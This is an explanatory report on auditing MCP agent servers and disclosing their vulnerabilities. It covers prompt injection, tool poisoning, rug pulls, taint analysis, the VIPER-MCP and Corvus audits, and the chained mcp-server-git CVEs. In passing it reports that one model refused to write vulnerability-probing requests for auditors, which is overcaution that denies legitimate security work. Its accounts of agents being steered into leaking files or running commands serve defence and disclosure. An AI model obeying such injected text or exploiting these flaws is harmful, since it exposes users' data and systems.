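# Security Auditing and Vulnerability Disclosure for Fast-Growing AI Agent Infrastructure

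## Agent protocols, their servers and the vocabulary of disclosure

An AI agent is an application in which a language model uses other software to carry out tasks for a user. It can read files, query databases, run commands and call online services. The model itself only produces text. Agent infrastructure is the software that turns this text into actions, and a flaw in it can give an attacker whatever access the agent has. Security auditing means examining this software for flaws. Vulnerability disclosure is the process of reporting a flaw to the people who can fix it and, later, to the public.

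The most widely used standard in this field is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that AI applications use to discover and call outside tools and data sources. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. Developers write one MCP server for a service, and every application that supports the protocol can use it. Without a shared standard, they would have to write a separate connector for each pairing of an application with a service.

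### The parts of agent infrastructure

An MCP connection has a host, a client and a server. The host is the AI application a person uses, such as a chat program or a coding assistant. The server is a program that offers tools, data or prompt templates. The client is the part of the host that holds the connection to one server, so a host that uses five servers runs five clients. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a chapter of the specification, makes the host responsible for enforcing security. The host keeps the full conversation, passes each server only the information it needs, and controls any exchange between servers.

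The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts MCP, divides what a server offers into tools, resources and prompts. A tool is a function the model can call, such as a file search. A resource is data the host can give the model, and a prompt is a reusable template.

Most developers build on an SDK, a library of ready-made code for servers and clients, instead of writing the protocol's messages by hand. A flaw in an SDK can therefore recur in everything built on it. Agent frameworks are larger toolkits for assembling whole agents. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang et al., 2026), an audit of open-source servers, lists LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGen as frameworks that have adopted MCP. Registries are directories or marketplaces where people find servers to install. Smithery, Glama and PulseMCP each list thousands of servers from community contributors. Google's A2A is a separate standard that coordinates communication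 between agents, while MCP connects agents to tools (SerpApi, *The State of MCP*).

Skills, a newer kind of add-on, are packages of written guidance that a model loads when a task calls for them. In November 2026 Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced a public beta in which a server can supply skills alongside its tools. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Claude的MCP迎来升级* (2026) that these skills hold expert knowledge, recommended practice and multi-step workflows, and that they update with the server, so users don't have to install them separately. This is convenient, but a reviewer who approved the text of a skill last week cannot assume that the model reads the same text today.

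### Growth from 2024 to 2026

MCP began in the summer of 2024 as a proposal by David Soria Parra to Justin Spahr-Summers, and Anthropic published it as open source on 25 November. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists the milestones since then. Support for remote servers and authorization arrived in March 2025, formal governance in July, and a preview of the official MCP Registry in September. In December 2025 the project moved from Anthropic to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. A major revision of the protocol followed in July 2026, and a beta of skills in October.

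MCP use grew much faster in the second year than in the first. Monthly SDK downloads passed 90 million in November 2025. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion a month at the July 2026 release, and the figure exceeded 700 million in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. Soria Parra and Delimarsky put the total since launch at 5 billion, with more than 4.5 billion in the last year. These figures don't count developers or servers, because automated build systems download the same library repeatedly. However, Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that actual calls also grew, with MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users more than doubling in August 2026 to 98 times their January level.

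The number of published servers is harder to determine. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, a third-party tally drawn almost entirely from the official registry, showed 78,140 listings on 5 December 2026. It had install counts for only 24,806 of them. A listing is evidence that someone published a server, but not that anyone runs it.

### One session, step by step

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a user asking an assistant about the weather in New York. The sequence of messages would be the same for a tool that deletes a database.

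Under the Model Context Protocol specification of November 2025, a session opened with a handshake in which the client sent its protocol version and the optional features it supported, the server replied with its own, and the client confirmed that it was ready. The server's reply could also include free-text instructions. The revision of 28 July 2026 removed the handshake. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's features, so any copy of a server can answer it, and a client can send an optional discovery request to get a server's features in advance. Older servers still require the handshake, so Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) recommends that a client supporting both generations of the protocol probe a local server first and fall back to the handshake if the server does not recognise the probe.

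The client then requests the list of tools. The server returns one entry, with the name "get_weather", a description ("Get current weather information for a location") and a schema, which formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts. This schema requires one text input, the location. The host places this information in the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. A server can add, remove or reword tools between one request and the next.

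The model then compares the user's question with the available tool descriptions and produces a structured request to call "get_weather" with the location "New York". The client, not the model, sends the call to the server, which runs the function behind the tool and returns the result as text, "72°F, partly cloudy". The host adds that text to the context, and the model either answers the user or calls another tool.

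The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call after the model chooses it and before it runs, as did the first version, Model Context Protocol (2024). The recommendation uses "should", which marks advice in technical standards, rather than "must", which marks a requirement, so a host that runs every call without confirmation still conforms.

Two points in this sequence matter most for security. One is where outside text enters the context. Tool descriptions, written by the server's author, enter before any tool has run. Results enter afterwards and may contain text from anyone, such as the sender of an email, the owner of a web page or a stranger who filed a bug report. Resources, prompt templates and skills add to the same context. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a study of servers on the public internet, traces several classes of vulnerability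 to this arrangement, because the model treats descriptions and resource contents as trusted when it composes the inputs for its next call.

The other point is when the server runs the function, which it does with its own permissions, regardless of whose words led to the call. As Sun and colleagues observe, MCP standardises the form of a call but does not enforce limits on privilege or check that a tool's code matches its description. A weather tool that also reads the user's documents would still produce valid messages.

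### Local and remote servers

MCP currently has two transports, or modes of connection. In the STDIO transport, the host starts the server as a process on the same machine and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. In the HTTP transport, the server runs independently and clients reach it over a network.

| | STDIO transport | HTTP transport |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the server | The host, on the user's machine | The operator, often on a cloud platform |
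| Who can send it requests | The client that started it | Anyone who can reach its address, unless the operator restricts access |
| Whose permissions it has | The user's | The operator's, plus any access that users grant it |
| How tool descriptions change | Usually through a new version of the package | Whenever the operator wishes |

Padilla notes that an STDIO server runs under the user's identity and inherits the user's files and process environment. That environment often includes access keys for other services. Model Context Protocol's official *Security Best Practices* recommends confining such servers to a sandbox, a restricted environment with few privileges. It also recommends warning users that a server otherwise has the same privileges as the client. No one can reach the process directly from another network, but outside text can still reach it through the model. Sun and colleagues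 assume this route in their audit, where the attacker never contacts the server and only influences something the agent reads. The host also takes the command that starts the server from a configuration file, so anyone who controls that file can run a program on the machine. Researchers and MCP's makers disagree about whether this counts as a vulnerability.

HTTP servers are exposed in a more familiar way. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, teaching material from a maker of security-testing software, treats an MCP server as an ordinary web interface that accepts requests from any program. An attacker can therefore call the tools directly, without going through the model. Padilla points out that common hosting platforms give each server a public address without requiring a login, and that the tool list then shows what the server can do. By May 2026 the internet-scanning company Censys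 had identified more than 21,000 publicly accessible MCP endpoints. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) only recommends authentication, although the rules for servers that use authentication have tightened.

Permissions are also more complicated in the remote case. The security consultant Schneider notes in *Why MCP security is different* that the protocol does not inherently give a server the identity of the user behind a request. Unless the operator adds a check, a server with broad rights may perform an action for one user that only another user should be allowed to perform. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem.

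Some local servers use HTTP as well, and they combine the risks. In a DNS rebinding attack, a malicious website changes the network address behind its domain name to that of the visitor's machine. Scripts on the page can then send requests to a server listening there. The Model Context Protocol specification requires HTTP servers to check which website a request came from and recommends that local ones accept connections only from the same machine.

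### Honest mistakes, manipulated models and malicious components

Reports on MCP security often group three problems together as "MCP vulnerabilities". These problems have different causes, and a remedy for one may have no effect on the others.

An ordinary coding flaw is a mistake in a server built without malicious intent. Sun and colleagues found one in bytebot, a popular open-source agent that operates a desktop computer. A tool for writing files inserted the requested file path, unchecked, into a command that ran with administrator rights, which unintentionally let the caller run commands. Such a flaw has a definite location in the code, and the maintainer can correct it and release a new version.

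An attacker can manipulate the model even if no server has a flaw. In prompt injection, the attacker places text where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. Suppose an assistant has tools from three servers, one to read email, one to open documents and one to send messages. If an incoming email asks the assistant to send a private document to a stranger and the model complies, all three tools have worked as intended. In a post on tool annotations, the labels a server uses to describe how its tools behave, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project argued that because users combine tools from several servers, "the risk profile is a property of the session, not of any single server." An auditor who examines each server separately may therefore find nothing wrong.

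The same post relays a proposal to label tools according to whether they read private data, take in untrusted content or can send data out, and to have the host prevent a session that has taken in untrusted content from doing all three. This would address the email case but would not help against a dishonest server, which can mislabel its tools, so the specification tells clients to distrust annotations from servers they do not already trust.

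A malicious component is one whose author intends the harm. The harm may come from code that copies the user's keys or from hidden instructions in a tool description, which researchers call tool poisoning. In a "rug pull", the server behaves well until the user has approved it, then changes what its tools do. Schneider observes that the operator of a remote server can change descriptions at will, whereas a local package needs an update, which users can inspect but few do. Reporting privately to the maintainer is pointless because the maintainer is the attacker. The useful response is to remove the component from registries and warn the people who installed it.

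One incident can involve more than one category. In the attacks that Sun and colleagues studied, manipulated text steers the model, but the damage depends on a coding flaw in the tool it calls. Fixing that flaw blocks the attack even if the model remains just as easy to steer.

Classification also affects the count. Sun and colleagues exclude tools whose stated purpose is to run commands, reasoning that a tool which does what it advertises has no flaw. Padilla counts 687 tool instances on public servers that offered command execution without access controls. Both choices are reasonable, because Sun and colleagues look for code that departs from its author's intention, while Padilla looks for dangerous functions that strangers can reach, but adding their results together would make little sense.

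### Command injection, path traversal and SSRF

Three classes of coding flaw recur throughout the literature on MCP servers. Sun and colleagues group them as "taint-style" vulnerabilities, in which a value from outside the program reaches a sensitive operation without an adequate check.

Command injection lets input meant as data run as a command on the machine. It typically happens when a program builds a line of text and passes it to a shell, the part of an operating system that interprets typed commands. For example, a tool might make thumbnails by inserting a picture's file name into such a line. In a shell, some punctuation marks end one command and start another. If the file name contains one of these marks followed by the name of the computer's calendar program, the machine makes the thumbnail and then displays a calendar. The calendar is harmless, but whoever chose the file name has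 chosen what the computer runs. The usual fix is to pass the file name separately, so that the shell never interprets it.

Path traversal lets a request reach files outside the permitted folder. For example, a recipe tool should open only files in a folder of recipes. But file systems accept a notation for "one folder up", and a request that uses it can make the tool open a shopping list in a neighboring folder. To prevent this, the program works out the full location of the requested file, then checks that it is inside the permitted folder.

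Server-side request forgery, or SSRF, makes a server send requests to addresses an attacker chooses, including internal ones. For example, if an office runs a tool that previews web pages, an outsider could give it the address of the office printer's status page, which they cannot open directly, and the tool would show them its contents. The metadata service that many cloud platforms provide at a fixed internal address is a more valuable target because it can return credentials. The Model Context Protocol guidance also describes the reverse case, in which a malicious server supplies internal addresses while a client is setting up a login, and the client makes the forged requests.

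Exploiting these flaws is less predictable when the attacker has to go through a model. Sun and colleagues found that an agent may pick a different tool from the one the attacker wants, or rewrite an input that looks dangerous. This gives some protection to a server that only a model can call, but none to an open HTTP server, where the attacker supplies the input directly.

### The vocabulary of disclosure

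The maintainer is the person or group that controls a software project and can release a fix. A large product's maintainer may be a company with a security team, while many MCP servers have a single developer.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw to the maintainer privately and publishes the details later, ideally once a fix exists. The agreed period before publication, called the embargo, gives the maintainer time to work before attackers learn of the flaw, but it also leaves users uninformed. Padilla used a 90-day embargo for 68 vulnerabilities, 19 of which were public when the study appeared.

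A security advisory is a notice that describes a vulnerability, the versions it affects and the available remedy. Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, where a finder and a maintainer can draft a GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA) in private and then publish it. A CVE, such as CVE-2025-6514, is a public identifier for one known vulnerability that lets different databases and scanning tools refer to the same flaw. CVSS is a standard severity score from 0 to 10, based on factors such as whether an attack can be made over a network, whether it requires a login and how much damage it can do. Advisories usually give the base score, which does not reflect how many people run the software.

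These conventions developed around unintentional flaws in products with a known maintainer and numbered versions. They work well for a path traversal flaw in an MCP server, but poorly for a prompt injection spread across three servers, because no single project has a faulty version to list. Even ordinary flaws can be hard to report. Padilla found that in July 2026 the MCP ecosystem had no standardised channel for reporting vulnerabilities, so a researcher with findings in dozens of servers had to work out whom to tell, and how, for each one.

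## Reviewing source code

Tens of thousands of MCP servers have public source code, so a reviewer can look for flaws without the maintainer's permission and without touching a running system. Reviewers use three methods of increasing depth. Pattern matching compares code with a list of known mistakes. Taint analysis traces whether outside input can reach a dangerous operation unchecked. In manual review, a person reads the code and compares what it does with its documented behavior. One laptop can run pattern matching on hundreds of servers within days. Manual review takes an expert's time for every server, but it can find flaws that no rule describes.

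### Matching known patterns

A pattern-matching scanner uses a set of rules that each describe code that is usually a mistake. One rule might match text in the format of an access key, and another might match a line that turns off website certificate checks. The scanner reports every match, regardless of what the program is for.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li et al., 2025), later published in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology*, was the first large study of this kind on MCP servers. In March 2025 the researchers collected 1,899 open-source servers, 343 from a list maintained by Anthropic and 1,556 by searching GitHub for code that imports an MCP SDK. The abstract lists all 1,899 servers as evaluated, but the security scans covered fewer. To exclude toy projects, the researchers dropped every server with fewer than ten GitHub stars, then ran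 SonarQube, a widely used general-purpose scanner, on the remaining 583.

SonarQube flagged 42 of these servers, or 7.2%, with 277 findings. The most common problem was credential exposure, in 3.6% of servers. Developers had left access keys for services such as OpenAI, Gemini and GitHub in public files, where anyone could copy them and run up charges or open private code. Missing access control was next, at 1.4%. Some of the findings have little to do with MCP. The five servers with more than five findings each were all larger products that had added MCP as an extra feature, and 85% of their findings were in deployment configuration files.

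The overall rate looks low compared with the 46% of Python packages that had at least one security issue in earlier research cited by Hasan and colleagues. They conclude that general-purpose tools find only some of the security issues. The smaller size of MCP servers may explain some of the gap, since the median server had about 925 lines of code, against roughly 21,000 in the ordinary open-source projects they use for comparison.

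The kinds of flaw that SonarQube found support their conclusion better than the rate does. None of the eight patterns was command injection, path traversal or SSRF, and only one server had an input-validation problem. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) examined 24 MCP vulnerabilities with CVE numbers and traced 18 of them to insufficient input validation. Seven of the 24 were command injections and five were path traversals. Published CVEs are not a random sample, because researchers tend to report what looks serious. Even so, a scan that almost never reports input-validation problems, the cause of three quarters of these CVEs, is probably missing many of them. SonarQube found nothing in the 61 servers that companies maintain for their own products, but this is weak evidence that those servers are safe.

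General-purpose scanners also cannot recognise the hidden instructions of tool poisoning. To detect these instructions, Hasan and colleagues used mcp-scan, a scanner from Invariant Labs that examines the descriptions a server returns. They had to install each server and supply its access keys and supporting services, so they drew a random sample of 83. Only 60 scans worked at first, but 73 worked after the maintainers of mcp-scan fixed a fault in the tool.

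The scanner reported possible tool poisoning in four of the 73 servers it scanned (5.5%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 13%. Hasan and colleagues kept both headline figures, 7.2% and 5.5%, in an April 2026 revision of the article, presenting them side by side as shares of "servers" although the first comes from 583 scans and the second from 73.

Because mcp-scan reads descriptions, not code, it also missed problems that the researchers noticed while setting up the servers by hand. A server for Apple's Notes application required full disk access. A server for the Godot game engine came with automatic approval for sensitive operations, so an agent could carry them out without asking the user.

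### Taint analysis

Command injection is difficult to find by pattern matching because the dangerous line often looks like ordinary code. A line that runs a command or opens a file is a flaw only if an outsider can control the value it uses. Taint analysis therefore follows values through the program. The places where outside values enter are sources, the dangerous operations are sinks, and a check or conversion that makes a value safe is a sanitizer. The analysis reports any path it finds from a source to a sink with no sanitizer on it.

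In an MCP server, the sources are the arguments that the model fills in when it calls a tool. In the earlier example of a thumbnail tool, the picture's file name is the source and the function that runs the shell command is the sink. The analysis can follow the file name from source to sink even if the program passes it through several functions and joins it to other text. If the developer has neutralised the punctuation that a shell treats as special, the analysis recognises the sanitizer and raises no alert.

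Sun and colleagues built their auditing system, VIPER-MCP, on this method. They wrote queries for CodeQL, GitHub's tool for searching code by its structure, one each for command injection, path traversal and SSRF. The queries list 93 sinks in JavaScript and TypeScript and 274 in Python. A flow that ends in any other function raises no alert, so the analysis depends heavily on how complete the lists are.

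The first pass over the code produces alerts that give a file and a position in it. A developer could find the suspect code from that, but triggering the flaw requires starting from a particular tool. Bytebot, the desktop agent in which Sun and colleagues found a flaw, offers 16 tools with overlapping purposes, and only some of them lead to the dangerous line.

A second pass connects alerts to tools. It lists every function in the program with its first and last line, then finds the smallest function that encloses the source of each alert. It also retraces the flow from source to sink as an independent check. This produces a chain linking a named tool to a class of flaw at a given line. Where several tools might lead to the same flaw, VIPER-MCP creates a chain for each and tries them all.

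### Confirming a flaw through an agent

An alert from taint analysis still needs to be confirmed, because the program may contain a check that the analysis did not recognise, or an agent may never send the value that would cause harm. VIPER-MCP tests an alert by starting the server in an isolated environment, connecting an agent to it and giving the agent requests in ordinary language.

For each chain, a language model writes four requests that have the same aim but differ in style. One might present the task as a step in a longer workflow, and another as the diagnosis of a fault. The agent reads each request, selects a tool and fills in its arguments. Monitoring code attached to the sinks records whether the program reaches them and with what values, because the agent's own account of what happened may be wrong.

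A language model then gives each attempt two scores from 0 to 10, one for whether the agent chose the intended tool and one for how far the attacker's value travelled towards the sink. If the agent chose the wrong tool, the next round changes the framing of the request. If it chose the right tool but the value did not reach the sink, the next round changes only the value. Each round again tries four styles and keeps the best. Sun and colleagues separate the two kinds of revision because fixing one problem can easily undo progress on the other.

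Most of the difficulty arises because the agent often rewrites arguments. Models learn to produce sensible inputs, and a value that exploits a flaw usually looks like a typing error, so the agent tends to repair it. By the third round, VIPER-MCP had found a value that would exploit a command injection in context-sync, a server that runs Git commands, but the agent escaped the punctuation before sending it, which made it harmless. The agent forwarded the value unchanged only after several more rounds of reframing, and the system recorded a visible effect in the eighth round.

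A similar thing happened with lanhu-mcp, a server for managing project messages. One of its tools takes a web address, extracts what should be a project number and uses it in a file path without checking that it is a number. When the request contained something other than a number there, the agent replaced it with a plausible number. The attacker's value took four rounds to reach the function that opens files.

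If an auditor tests a suspected flaw once through an agent and nothing happens, the auditor cannot tell whether the server is secure or the agent corrected the malicious input. VIPER-MCP distinguishes the two by comparing the value in the request with the value the agent sent to the server. A real attacker would not have monitoring code inside the victim's server, but could test the attack on a private copy if the server is open source. An attack that works on the copy might still fail against a user whose agent runs on a different model.

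Sun and colleagues collected 47,647 GitHub repositories and kept 39,884 after removing clients, SDKs, duplicates and servers in other programming languages. In these, they found 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 67 of which had received CVE numbers when they wrote the paper. They counted a vulnerability only if a request to the agent led to an observable effect on the server.

The 106 flaws amount to roughly one for every 376 repositories, far below the 7.2% from SonarQube, but the two figures measure different things. Hasan and colleagues counted any match with a rule, whether or not anyone could exploit it. Sun and colleagues looked for only three classes of flaw and required a working demonstration of each flaw they counted. They also had to start the servers, some of which depend on outside services that were unavailable during the scan, so the 106 are best read as a minimum.

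Sun and colleagues used an ablation study to learn which parts of the system mattered. They ran the system on 130 servers with known flaws, then repeated the test with one component removed or replaced at a time.

| Version of VIPER-MCP | Flawed servers missed, out of 130 | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 10 | 7.7% |
| No second pass to tie alerts to tools | 45 | 34.6% |
| Next request to revise chosen at random instead of by score | 53 | 40.8% |
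| One general method of revision instead of two | 44 | 33.8% |

All three changes raised the number of misses at least fourfold, so good taint analysis alone does not explain the result. The 7.7% miss rate is probably too favorable, because VIPER-MCP had itself discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130 servers. Sun and colleagues attribute the ten misses to classes of flaw that the system does not cover, such as SQL injection, in which input alters a database query. Those misses presumably all fall among the 63 servers whose flaws other people had found, which would make the miss rate for that group about 16%. Two other scanners missed far more on the same test set.

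The choice of language model made a larger difference than any component. In a separate test on the 130 servers, the system triggered flaws in up to 88 when GPT-5.4-mini wrote and scored the requests. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in that role, it triggered flaws in at most two, because the model refused to write requests that probe for vulnerabilities. Developers train models to refuse such work so that attackers cannot use them, but the refusals also affect auditors.

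### Reading code against what it promises

Taint analysis can show that a caller's value reaches a function that opens files. Whether the caller should have that power depends on the program's purpose, which is often not stated in the code.

Language models can read code without fixed rules, but in one large test, few of the vulnerabilities they reported were confirmed as exploitable. In *Hunt Them All*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser used an agent based on Google's Gemini to review more than 19,000 repositories of MCP servers. The agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second pass with the same model, instructed to remove unfounded reports, still kept over 15,000. The researchers then gave a random sample of 2,287 to an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438. They checked those by hand and confirmed 93 as exploitable.

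In 56.4% of the 438 cases, the agent had ignored the context. For example, it reported an SQL injection that would let a caller change a database, although the server already let the caller do so by other means. It also reported flaws in STDIO servers that an attacker could use only after gaining direct access to the machine, which would itself be a worse problem. Oliveira and Fiser caution that some of these reports could still matter in unusual circumstances, such as when an attacker has taken over the connection between an agent and its model. Nobody checked the 1,849 reports that the Claude agent discarded, so the sample may contain more than 93 genuine flaws. The experiment used models from 2025, and stronger models may well produce fewer false reports.

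A flaw in Anthropic's own Git server, mcp-server-git, shows what a human reader can contribute. Git records the history of a project's files in a repository, and the server lets an agent use Git. It is a reference implementation, an example of how to build such a server properly. Shahar Tal, chief executive of the security company Cyata, told The Hacker News (2026) that it is "the one developers are expected to copy".

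According to Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, a researcher there found CVE-2025-68145 while reading the official servers' code to learn how they worked. A user can start mcp-server-git with a setting meant to restrict the agent to one repository. But each tool call also includes a repository path, and the server used that path without checking it against the setting. An agent manipulated by prompt injection could therefore open any repository on the machine that the server had permission to read.

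The tool for creating repositories, git_init, also accepted any folder (CVE-2025-68143). Creating an empty repository does no harm by itself, but combined with the other missing boundary check, this flaw let an attacker turn a folder of private login keys into a repository and then use the server's other tools to read the keys into the model's context. The attacker would still need another way to send the keys out.

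Cyata found the third flaw, CVE-2025-68144, in the tool that compares two versions of a project. The tool expects the name of a version and passes it to Git's command line. Git, like many programs, treats a value that begins with a dash as an option, and one of its options writes the result of a comparison to a file. A caller who supplied that option could overwrite any file the server could write to, often leaving it empty. Security specialists call this argument injection. It resembles command injection, but the attacker changes the behaviour of the intended program instead of starting another one.

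The most serious attack involved a second server. Many users run mcp-server-git alongside Anthropic's Filesystem server, which lets an agent write files, or in a code editor that can write files itself. Git's configuration can name a command to run whenever Git stages certain files for a commit. An attacker could have the agent create a repository in a folder where it was allowed to write, then use the Filesystem server, working as intended, to put such a configuration there. If the attacker then had the agent stage a matching file through the Git server, Git would run the attacker's command.

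Automated tools might have caught some of this. A taint query could in principle follow a value from a tool call to Git's command line, but only if it included the right sink. The list of sinks that Sun and colleagues published for Python includes several libraries that run commands, but not GitPython, which mcp-server-git uses. The git_init flaw is harder for any automated tool to detect, because git_init is meant to create a repository in a folder the caller chooses. That was a flaw only because of what the server as a whole was supposed to do. The maintainers removed git_init because the server should work only on existing repositories, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-68143 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database.

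Cyata sent its first report, covering the boundary and git_init, on 24 June 2025 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities. The next day it received the status "informative", meaning it called for no immediate fix. The researchers kept looking for a more direct impact and on 6 July sent a second report with the argument injection and the route to running commands. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it on 10 September. Version 2025.9.25 removed git_init. The fix for the other two flaws followed on 17 December, almost six months after the first report, along with CVE records for all three. Cyata published its account on 20 January 2026, the same day as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026).

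The June report described the missing boundary check. Its cause stayed the same afterwards, but the evidence of harm changed. A human reviewer who finds a broken promise may therefore have to build an attack before the maintainer treats it as a vulnerability. The severity ratings also differed. GitHub scored the three flaws between 6.3 and 6.5 out of 10 (medium) under CVSS version 4, while He and colleagues list all three as critical.

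The December fix made the server resolve the full paths of the permitted and requested repositories, including any symbolic links, before comparing them. OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), a record in an open vulnerability database, describes this check but lists the fixed version as both 2025.12.17 and 2025.12.18 in different places. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* gives 2025.12.18, as does Cyata. For the argument injection, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that the server now rejects values beginning with a dash and checks that the value refers to a real version of the project.

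These repairs did not fully restore the boundary. The git_add tool, which selects files for the next saved version, checked the repository but not the individual files, so a caller could select a file outside the repository. A later step could send that file to an online copy of the project. The maintainers fixed this in version 2026.1.14, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) dates the public record to 26 February 2026.

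A common piece of advice, which He and colleagues also give, is that servers which wrap a program such as Git should use a library or another interface that avoids the shell. The flaw in git_add arose even though the developers had used a library function, because that function lacked a boundary check that the Git program performs itself. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-27735*, the fix was to call Git instead, and the outside researcher who reported the flaw also contributed the code. A reviewer has to know what each function checks, whichever approach the developer chose.

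### Deployment settings and closed servers

Source code shows what a server can do, but the operator decides how it runs. The same program may run on a company network behind a login or on the public internet without one. Hasan and colleagues could examine configuration files that developers published with their code, but an operator can change those settings. Sun and colleagues excluded authentication and deployment from their audit. Padilla tested live servers and found that 91.8% had no layer for OAuth, the standard MCP uses to control access to remote servers. A code review could show whether a server supports OAuth, but not how many operators had turned it on.

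Deployment can also make a flaw less serious than it appears in the code. Oliveira and Fiser recommend running servers in containers, isolated environments with their own file systems, so that a path traversal reaches only the files inside. They also suggest firewall rules to limit SSRF. A reviewer who reads only the code cannot tell whether an operator has taken either precaution.

Outside reviewers cannot read the source code of a remote server if its operator keeps it private. The studies by Hasan and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues used public GitHub repositories, so they left out these servers. Publishing the code only partly solves this, because someone who connects to a remote server has no simple way to confirm that the operator runs the published version. Outside reviewers can examine such a server only by sending it requests and observing its responses.

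## Testing running servers

Dynamic testing, which means sending inputs to a running program and observing what it does, is useful even when a server's code is public, because the live server may not match it. An operator may run an older version, put another program in front of the server, or leave the login to the hosting platform. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) examined 76 reachable remote servers. Of the 56 hosted by Smithery, 53 required a login, compared with 10 of the 20 hosted elsewhere. Smithery enforces the login at a gateway in front of the server, so a reviewer who read only the server's code could wrongly conclude that it was open to everyone.

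A registry entry is not a reliable guide to the live server either. For *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), Kraishan collected all 72,606 version records in the official MCP registry in August 2026. None contained the server's tool definitions, so the registry cannot show when a tool changes. Kraishan also compared successive versions of 8,900 servers. In 40.6% of the servers, a description or destination had changed while the identifiers stayed the same. Much of this may be harmless rewording, but 370 servers had moved their remote endpoint to a different host under the same name, and the protocol does not alert existing clients to the move.

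### Finding servers on the internet

No complete directory of remote MCP servers exists, so a survey has to begin by searching for them. In July 2026 Padilla used a program called Petrel to collect candidate addresses from eleven sources. The sources were public certificate logs, which record the domain names of encrypted websites; the code platforms GitHub and Hugging Face; the package registries npm and PyPI; the MCP directories Smithery, Glama and PulseMCP; and the internet-scanning services Censys, FOFA and Shodan.

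Many candidates were ordinary websites or dead addresses. Petrel confirmed a server by sending it the opening message of the MCP handshake and checking that the reply was well formed and contained a protocol version and a list of features. It also tried an older form of the HTTP transport. Servers that answered with an authentication error stayed on the candidate list, but Padilla did not count them as confirmed or test them further.

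| Run | Candidates | Confirmed servers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Not recorded | 72 |
| 18 July | 3,485 | 140 |
| 21 July | 3,948 | 464 |
| 24 July | 4,110 | 296 |

After removing duplicates, Padilla had 640 confirmed servers, about 3% of the 21,000 endpoints that Censys had identified in May. A second program, Corvus, tested 414 of them. The other 226 rejected its probes, replied in a form it could not use or had gone offline. The 414 tested servers were easy to find and gave usable replies, so they may not resemble the rest.

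A survey that used the same method today would also miss some newer servers. Four days after Padilla's last run, the July revision of MCP removed the handshake. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, sent both the old handshake and the new discovery request to 1,000 servers chosen at random from the official registry. In November, 549 of these showed which generation of the protocol they supported without requiring a login. Of the 549, 26 (about 5%) answered only the new request, so a scanner that relied on the handshake would have missed them. The count was 29 in October, so the problem had not grown.

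### What Padilla's tests found

Of Corvus's 34 test modules, 13 examine what a server declares about itself and 21 send it test requests. One module compares tool descriptions with 47 known phrasings of hidden instructions. Another sends tools inputs containing shell special characters, then looks for signs that the server interpreted them. To detect a rug pull, Corvus requests the list of tools twice, either 30 seconds apart or with a tool call in between, and checks whether the tools changed without the notification the protocol provides for. Padilla did not run the denial-of-service modules against live servers.

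Corvus gives each finding a confidence score from 0 to 100. Suspicious wording alone scores below 40, and Corvus leaves it out of its main output. A moderate response delay scores 40 to 70, a long delay or other strong behavioural evidence scores 71 to 84, and direct evidence that the server ran a command scores at least 85. Padilla reviewed every finding that scored 70 or more and, for those rated high or critical, also built a separate demonstration and ran it against the live server. The thresholds are rules of thumb, and Padilla has not yet tested the modules against servers with known flaws.

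| Class of finding | Servers affected, out of 414 | Highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or missing authentication | 380 | High |
| Malformed protocol messages accepted | 52 | Medium |
| Tool poisoning | 47 | Critical |
| Command injection | 38 | Critical |
| Input schema not enforced | 31 | Medium |
| SSRF | 29 | Critical |
| Manipulated resource addresses, including path traversal | 24 | High |
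| Prompt injection | 22 | High |
| Exposed access tokens | 18 | High |
| Supply-chain indicators | 14 | Medium |

Most of these entries are unconfirmed alerts. Excluding the authentication row, the table lists 275 pairings of a server with a class of finding, while Padilla confirmed and reported only 68 vulnerabilities. One report may cover several servers that run the same package, which would explain part of the difference. Still, a stranger could not necessarily run commands on all 38 servers listed under command injection.

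The evidence is stronger for some confirmed cases than for others. The document search tool in the server lectorium-corpus-mcp inserted the search text directly into a database query. When Padilla sent text that added an always-true condition, the response became much larger, which is good evidence that the input had changed the query. In frootai, a server that builds instructions for a language model from a template, Padilla inserted text through a tool's input and saw it repeated word for word in the model's later responses. Padilla describes this as full control over the model's instructions. It shows that the text reached the model, but a model can repeat an instruction without obeying it. The maintainers of both servers have released patches.

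Padilla's evidence for SSRF is harder to interpret because it consists of response times. The document-processing server epwforge has a tool that fetches any web address it is given. When Padilla gave it the address of Amazon's internal metadata service, the response took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a baseline request. The paper describes the baseline in one place as a request to an unreachable address and in another as a benign request. Padilla concludes from the delay that the server can reach the metadata service and that its credentials are therefore accessible.

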